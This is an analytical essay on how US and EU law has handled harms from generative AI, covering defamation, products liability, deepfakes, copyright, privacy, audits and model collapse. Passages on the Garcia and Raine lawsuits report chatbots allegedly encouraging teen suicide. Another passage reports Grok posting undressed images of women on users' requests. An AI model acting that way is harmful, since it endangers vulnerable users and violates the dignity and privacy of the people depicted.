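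Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considered the case too weak to draw many lessons from, but noted that if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, there is little left to litigate. That would be bad for people who never saw the disclaimer and whose employer believed the false statement. But the ruling does not bind other courts, and a plaintiff would have a much better case if someone had believed the statement.

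### Products liability

Products liability does not depend on who counts as the publisher. Under strict liability, the plaintiff must show that the item is a product, that its design, manufacture or warnings were defective, and that the defect caused the injury, but need not prove that the maker was careless. Plaintiffs usually prove a design defect by showing that a safer design was feasible or that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

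Judges developed product liability rules for things like soda bottles and lawnmowers, and many of the rules required a tangible object. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over a risk model that New Jersey courts used in deciding whom to release before trial. Prosecutors had charged a released man with killing her son. The Third Circuit held that the model was not a product because it was not "tangible personal property distributed commercially".

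Fergusson and colleagues contrast this with a passage from *Gonzalez v. Google* (2021), in which Judge Ronald Gould proposed treating social media companies as sellers of products. They don't mention that the passage comes from his partial dissent, which has no legal force. *Rodgers* was a non-precedential opinion, so it didn't bind later courts either, and the question was more open than a conflict between two appeals courts would suggest.

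The important early ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had been talking to Character.AI's chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. According to Winston & Strawn (2025), the judge also rejected a First Amendment defense at that stage and held that Google could be liable as a component maker because it had allegedly helped build its models into the app.

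The distinction between the app and its ideas may be difficult to apply. A chatbot that encourages suicide does so in words, and a plaintiff can describe almost any harmful sentence as the result of poor design. The *Garcia* court did not have to resolve this, because Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case, JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The agreement in principle also covered several other suits, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

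OpenAI faces a larger group of cases. Matthew and Maria Raine sued it in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, they claim both strict liability and negligence over ChatGPT's design and lack of warnings. To prove negligence, they must show that OpenAI was careless, but they don't have to show that ChatGPT is a "product", so they could still pursue that claim if a judge decides it isn't one.

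Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* that OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of the platform. In a passage that the think tank AEI quotes, the company also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis lines or people he trusted. Families may find these arguments about causation harder to overcome than those about the definition of a product. But a jury could also take the referrals as evidence that the software had detected the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation.

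In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered *Raine* coordinated with similar suits in California's state courts (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) put the number of suits at twelve. Private plaintiffs filed four more in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week, mainly for saying that its products were safe. This kind of deception claim can succeed whether or not ChatGPT counts as a product.

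In three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

Even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would not address much of what EPIC's chapter covers, because products liability mainly concerns physical injury and property damage. The chapter also lists damaged reputations and artists' lost income, which ordinarily fall under defamation and copyright law.

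The European Union's new Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies only to products that companies place on the market after that date. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim, so the directive also covers only some of EPIC's nine types of harm.

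### Deepfakes

A deepfake victim's first opponent is usually another person. The report's case study is the Indian investigative journalist Rana Ayyub. In April 2018, a government source emailed her about a pornographic video that was spreading online. Someone had used an early deepfake tool to insert her likeness into it. Her home address and phone number then leaked, and she received death and rape threats.

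Fergusson and colleagues explain why American law often leaves such victims without a remedy. Many state laws on intimate images apply only to people who publish with an intent to harm, and the federal cyberstalking statute requires an intent to injure, harass or intimidate. A man who makes a fake for his friends' entertainment and never expects the woman to see it may have no such intent. Ayyub's case illustrates this gap poorly, since her attackers plainly wanted to hurt her. Her more basic problem was that a victim can't sue people she can't identify.

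Privacy law has a different gap, because the torts of intrusion upon seclusion and publication of private facts protect real secrets, and a fake assembled from public photos reveals none. The tort of false light, which covers misleading portrayals, fits better, but Fergusson and colleagues misstate its test. They write that the creator must have known, or recklessly disregarded, whether people would find the content highly offensive. Under the Restatement, the summary of American law they cite, the creator must have known, or recklessly disregarded, whether the portrayal was false. The maker of a deepfake nearly always knows it is false, so this part of the claim is easier to prove than they suggest, at least in the states that recognize the tort.

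The First Amendment also protects satire and many false statements. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Fergusson and colleagues argue that convincing fakes make this harder to prove. They are right if the defendant is a newspaper that was fooled by a fake, but not if the defendant created the fake.

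The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, closes part of the intent gap. It is now a federal crime to knowingly publish a realistic AI-made intimate image of an adult without consent, if the publisher meant to cause harm or the publication did cause harm. Matters of public concern are exempt. Fergusson and colleagues had asked for this kind of lower standard of intent. The Act's removal rule may do more for someone in Ayyub's position. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to take down such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, even if nobody knows who made it.

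The Act covers only intimate images, so a fake video of a journalist taking a bribe falls outside it. It punishes publishing an image or threatening to, but not making one and keeping it. It does not let victims sue, though in January 2026 the Senate passed a separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, that would. It also has no penalty for false removal requests, which people could use to suppress lawful images.

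It is less clear how the criminal provision would apply to an AI company whose own software posts the images, because Congress wrote it with a human publisher in mind. Around the start of 2026, for example, users of X asked its chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly.

### Copyright

In the United States, developers may copy protected works for training without a license if the copying counts as fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Fergusson and colleagues correctly called the question unsettled and opposed any special exemption for training on images. They also described fair use as very limited in scope, but the first rulings on generative AI favored developers more than that description suggests.

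Two of these came from the same federal court in San Francisco in June 2025. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* calls them the first detailed judicial analyses of the use of copyrighted books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use because it served a very different purpose from the books. He also held that Anthropic could scan books it had bought, but that downloading millions of pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not fair use.

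Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025. The law allows up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, or about $72 billion in total, so the company had a strong reason to avoid a trial. The settlement compensated for the piracy and did not change the ruling on training.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer but thought that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He worried that a model can flood the market with competing works even if it copies no particular book. The 13 authors who sued lost largely because they brought no meaningful evidence of this. EPIC's chapter listed the same harm, an "influx of AI-generated work" that affects the market for human work. Alsup had dismissed the idea in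 *Bartz*, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. If higher courts prefer Chhabria's view, authors who can show this harm with sales data could still win.

In an earlier case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (February 2025), a judge in Delaware rejected a startup's fair use defense for copying legal summaries to train a competing research tool. The tool did not generate text, and the startup appealed.

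In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled on the dispute between Getty Images and Stability AI, which EPIC uses as an example. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in Britain. The court held that the model was not itself an infringing copy because it does not store the images. Getty won only a narrow trademark point about its watermark, and the judge let it appeal on the copyright question. A week after the ruling, a Munich court took nearly the opposite view in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, holding that a model able to reproduce song lyrics contains copies of them.

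The chapter's discussion of who owns AI output was better supported. It reported the Copyright Office's position that copyright protects only human creativity, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted.

### Which arguments courts have accepted

Most of the rulings on generative AI come from trial courts, which do not bind one another. *Bouck* and *Garcia* were also rulings on motions to dismiss, where the judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true. "Accepted" in the table therefore often means only that a judge let the argument go forward.

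| EPIC's argument | Response so far |
|---|---|
| Immunity depends on the claim | Accepted: *Bouck* and *Suddeth* came out differently on the same day |
| A company that generates the harmful content loses immunity | Accepted in *Bouck*, which failed on other grounds |
| Scraped text is not "provided by" its author | Not reached in the cases above |
| Defamation law can reach invented falsehoods | Rejected on the facts in *Walters* |
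| Products liability can cover generative AI | Accepted in part in *Garcia*; OpenAI disputes it |
| Sexual deepfakes need a lower intent standard | Adopted by Congress, for publication only |
| Fair use has a very limited scope | Rejected for training in *Bartz*; accepted for pirated library copies |
| AI output can damage the market for human work | Accepted in principle in *Kadrey*, rejected in *Bartz* |

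## The recommendations, the report's reception and its sequel

The 31 recommendations at the end of the EPIC report are mostly about preventing harm, whereas lawsuits mostly come after it. Fergusson and colleagues address nine of them to legislators, five to agencies and seventeen to private actors, mainly companies that build or use generative AI. They don't rank the recommendations, estimate costs or set deadlines. A national privacy law and watermarks on protected images each get one bullet.

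Some of the 31 recommendations overlap, since mandatory audits appear under both legislators and agencies, and published environmental footprints under both agencies and companies. Three of the nine recommendations for legislators are to avoid granting AI companies broad immunity, creating a copyright exemption for training on images, and investing more in AI without comparable spending on evaluation and enforcement. Eight of the seventeen recommendations for private actors concern work, including retraining staff, sharing profits with the people whose labor built the systems, and raising wages as productivity rises. Employers could already do all of this, and "Generating Harms" doesn't explain why they would start.

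"Generating Harms" recommends tools "like Glaze" for detecting protected material in models, but Glaze isn't a detection tool. It makes small changes to an artist's images so that a model has trouble learning the style. The report also asks companies to publish their training sets. If a dataset is full of scraped phone numbers and family photos, publishing it would spread them further, so describing the sources would be safer.

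Two of the eight contributors each named their top three recommendations when Hendrix asked. Calli Schroeder wanted organizations to ask whether generative AI is the right tool, to map where a system's data comes from and where it goes, and to carry out impact assessments and audits. Ben Winters chose a federal law against deceiving voters, a data minimization rule and the publication of environmental footprints. An organization could carry out all of Schroeder's recommendations by itself, but most of Winters's would require action by Congress or an agency.

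### Data minimization and the open web

Winters told Hendrix that data minimization means collecting only the data a company needs to provide the product or service the consumer requested. EPIC's May 2024 sequel, *Generating Harms: Generative AI's New & Continued Impacts* (Fergusson, Geoghegan and colleagues, 2024), extends the rule to use, disclosure and retention. In one example, a shopper supplies an email address to verify an account and expects messages about the order. Under the rule, the shop could send those messages, but it could not pass the address to an AI developer or keep it forever in case it became useful.

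The rule is easy enough to apply to a chatbot's own users. The company needs a prompt to answer it, but it doesn't need to keep the prompt afterward to train the next model.

Data minimization is harder to apply to scraped training data. The 2023 report's privacy chapter ties minimization to the service that the user requested. A woman who posts a photo of her children on social media has requested nothing from an AI developer, so on a strict reading the developer may take nothing. The report's recommendations, however, describe the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), the federal bill EPIC favored, as limiting data to what is necessary for "the purpose for which the information was collected". This looser wording would allow almost everything, because a developer that scrapes the web to train a model can argue that it needs all of the data for that purpose.

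American privacy laws mostly avoid this question by exempting publicly available information. Legislators worry that the First Amendment protects collecting and using it, and in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. Fergusson and colleagues reply that people post things for particular reasons, such as letting employers find them on LinkedIn. Some never chose to publish the information, because someone else posted the picture or a site changed its design. Scraping also preserves a copy that the person can't correct or delete, and harmless facts from several sites can reveal something sensitive when a company combines them. Fergusson and colleagues predict that people who fear these harms will post less, so limits on scraping would also protect speech.

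These are good reasons for a law, but they don't show that it would survive a constitutional challenge. A narrow law might. In 2021 an Illinois judge rejected a First Amendment defense from Clearview AI, which had scraped billions of photos to build a facial recognition service, and let the case go ahead. But the Illinois law covers biometric data such as faceprints, and a rule about all public text that mentions people would restrict far more speech.

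The exemption also weakens the ADPPA, the bill EPIC favored most. The bill did not cover publicly available information, which included most posts on websites open to everyone. It could have restricted training on private messages or app data, but not most of the scraping that EPIC objects to in the privacy chapter.

Fergusson and colleagues write that minimization is "fundamentally at odds" with building large datasets from public information without disclosure or consent. The obvious objection is that applying it strictly would end training on web data, at least for general-purpose models. Developers can't get permission from everyone mentioned on a web page, and a filter can't remove all personal data without also removing most journalism. The amount of text required makes this harder. The sequel quotes an estimate from NIST, the US standards agency, that a model with 500 billion parameters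 (the numbers that training adjusts) would need 11 trillion tokens, or fragments of words.

EPIC says developers can build these tools "with less data". The privacy chapter gives no example, but researchers provided one in June 2025, when they released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, along with a model that performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size. This is encouraging, although those Llama models were about two years old by then. An open license also settles questions of copyright, not privacy, and the Common Pile includes public chat logs and discussion threads.

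European practice suggests a compromise. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes a minimization principle and has no general exemption for public information. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes how Ireland's regulator got Meta to pause its plan to train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024. Meta resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices, easier ways to object, measures to remove identifying details, and filters on the model's output. This compromise falls well short of EPIC's standard because it leaves it to users to object. It may also be legally vulnerable, since the Dutch regulator concluded in 2024 that most scraping violates European law.

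### Privacy, voters and footprints

The ADPPA had expired four months before EPIC asked Congress to pass it. A House committee had approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022, but it never got a floor vote, partly because California's leaders objected that it would override their state's law. A successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in June 2024 when the same committee canceled a scheduled vote on it, and expired the following January.

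Maryland went further with a privacy law that took effect in October 2025. It limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service that the consumer requests. This is close to EPIC's definition and stricter than the rule in most states with privacy laws, where companies may collect what their disclosed purposes require. But Maryland also exempts publicly available information, and the ADPPA, which EPIC wanted Congress to pass, would probably have overridden much of Maryland's law.

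The FTC made less progress on its commercial surveillance rule, which EPIC wanted as another way to require data minimization. The agency asked for public comments in August 2022 but had not proposed a rule by January 2025, when Republicans took over its leadership.

Winters's first choice was the Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act, which Winters wanted to include a right for the people harmed to sue. Barack Obama introduced a version as a senator in 2007, long before generative AI, but no version has become law. After the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that existing limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices, but the ruling does not apply to deceptive videos.

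Companies such as Google and Mistral voluntarily published some figures on environmental footprints in 2025. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document their energy use for regulators, but not to publish it. This is less than EPIC wanted, because outsiders can't check unpublished figures.

### Audits, and who they protect

EPIC asked for audits that would make government and commercial uses of AI "provably nondiscriminatory". A legislature would first have to choose what to prove. Suppose a bank uses a tool that catches 80% of the people who will default on a loan, and 80% of those it flags really would default. Both figures are the same for two groups of applicants, but half of group A and a fifth of group B would default. Out of 100 people in each group:

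| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| Share of reliable borrowers flagged | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

The tool is equally accurate for both groups by two reasonable measures, yet a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be turned down. Unless the tool is perfect, no adjustment can equalize all three measures while the groups' default rates differ. An audit can usefully report each measure, but an auditor can't certify the tool as "provably nondiscriminatory" until the law specifies which measure counts.

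In July 2026 Congress took up audits for a different reason. The FRONTIER Act proposed independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk for the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors also wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Public Citizen, urged the Senate to make independent audits mandatory and to let states go further. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by then.

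*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three serious bills on advanced AI that were pending on December 4. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

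The White House is moving faster on audits and has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors.

EPIC's request for mandatory audits is closer to being met than it was in 2023, but mostly because of concern about dangers that Winters had called speculative. The bills focus on what the most powerful models might do. A landlord who screens tenants with an ordinary chatbot would probably never be audited under them.

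### Halting a system, as Italy did

EPIC also wanted agencies to seek court orders stopping generative AI systems that lack necessary safeguards, and cited Italy as a model. On March 30, 2023, ten days after the ChatGPT data breach, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante used its own emergency power, whereas the FTC would usually need an order from a federal judge.

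The Garante suspended its ban on ChatGPT on April 11 in return for a list of changes, and the service was back in Italy before EPIC's report came out. OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave people in the EU a form for refusing the use of their data in training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. It also introduced an age check.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It said OpenAI had not reported the breach to it, had begun training on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, and had not told people enough about that use. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026 without examining any of these findings. Under the GDPR, the regulator where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases.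 Ireland's regulator had recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary in February 2024, so the court held that the Garante should have handed over the case.

The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The judge replied that a regulator's authority can change until it issues a final decision, and that separating completed violations from continuing ones would require ruling on the merits before deciding which regulator has authority. Two legal scholars, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, fear that no regulator may now have authority over OpenAI's conduct at launch, and that other foreign companies could escape pending cases by opening a subsidiary in time. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), which reports their argument, noted in June that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court.

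The ruling does little to affect EPIC's recommendation because the court annulled the fine, not the 2023 ban, and noted that the GDPR still lets national regulators take urgent provisional measures. Regulators still use orders and court applications. In September 2024, X agreed to stop training Grok on EU users' public posts after Ireland's regulator took it to court. In early 2025, the Garante restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek's use of Italians' data (Garante, 2026), and the ban was still in place in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. Halting a service for a few weeks seems to get results sooner than a fine, at least when the company wants to stay in the market.

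### Reception and the 2024 sequel

The known response to the 2023 report was modest. Hendrix called it a "great report" and recommended it to his listeners, and some short notices appeared elsewhere. EPIC attached it as an appendix to comments it sent to NIST in February and June 2024, but this does not show that NIST found it useful. It would be hard to credit the report with much of the later legislation, because several of its main requests to Congress and the FTC predated it.

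The sequel has chapters on elections, privacy, "data degradation" and the licensing of content for training. It adds labels for harms to society rather than to one person, which the nine harm types did not cover. It classifies lost trust in elections as a societal harm, the electricity and water used by data centers as an environmental harm, and doubt about evidence in criminal trials as a constitutional harm. Its privacy chapter also has the discrimination label that the original lacked.

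Fergusson and colleagues open that chapter by writing that no part of the first report had examined how generative AI damages privacy, although the first report had a six-page chapter on the subject. The new chapter repeats the old one's passage on strict data minimization almost word for word.

The licensing chapter has more new material. Google agreed to pay Reddit $60 million for users' posts, but the users got nothing. Exclusive deals could also lock smaller developers out of the market, so EPIC wants to prohibit them. EPIC also warned that developers might use licenses to avoid court rulings on copyright, but judges issued several in 2025.

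The final chapter praised President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI but warned that a later administration could overturn it. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### Model collapse

As AI text fills the web, scrapers collect it and developers train models on it. The sequel's boldest forecast is that, without quality checks, this would make models deteriorate rapidly until they were "entirely useless". In the next paragraph, the authors allow that the output might instead get much better and harder to tell from human work.

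The effect, known as model collapse, is real under some conditions. Each model learns from a finite sample, which contains few rare cases, so the next model sees even fewer. A simple version shows the arithmetic. Estimate the spread of a bell curve from n random points, draw n new points from the estimated curve, and repeat. With the standard maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected variance (a measure of spread) after t rounds is:

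original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 points, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on a small language model in a July 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When they kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the damage was minor.

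The web is closer to this milder case, because old pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had studied the difference in April 2024, a month before EPIC published its forecast. In their mathematical model, replacing all the data in every round makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so 100 rounds give 100 times the original error. If the new data joins the old, the error never exceeds the original by more than this factor:

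1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

Some later work is less reassuring. Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. That would be a serious problem for developers, though much less severe than models becoming useless.

EPIC's forecast assumed that developers would not check their data because they were unwilling to pay for it. But developers had strong commercial reasons to filter what they scraped. They also began to produce synthetic data deliberately, keeping code that passed tests and answers to math problems that a program could verify. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2024, although much more of the web is now AI-generated. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow.
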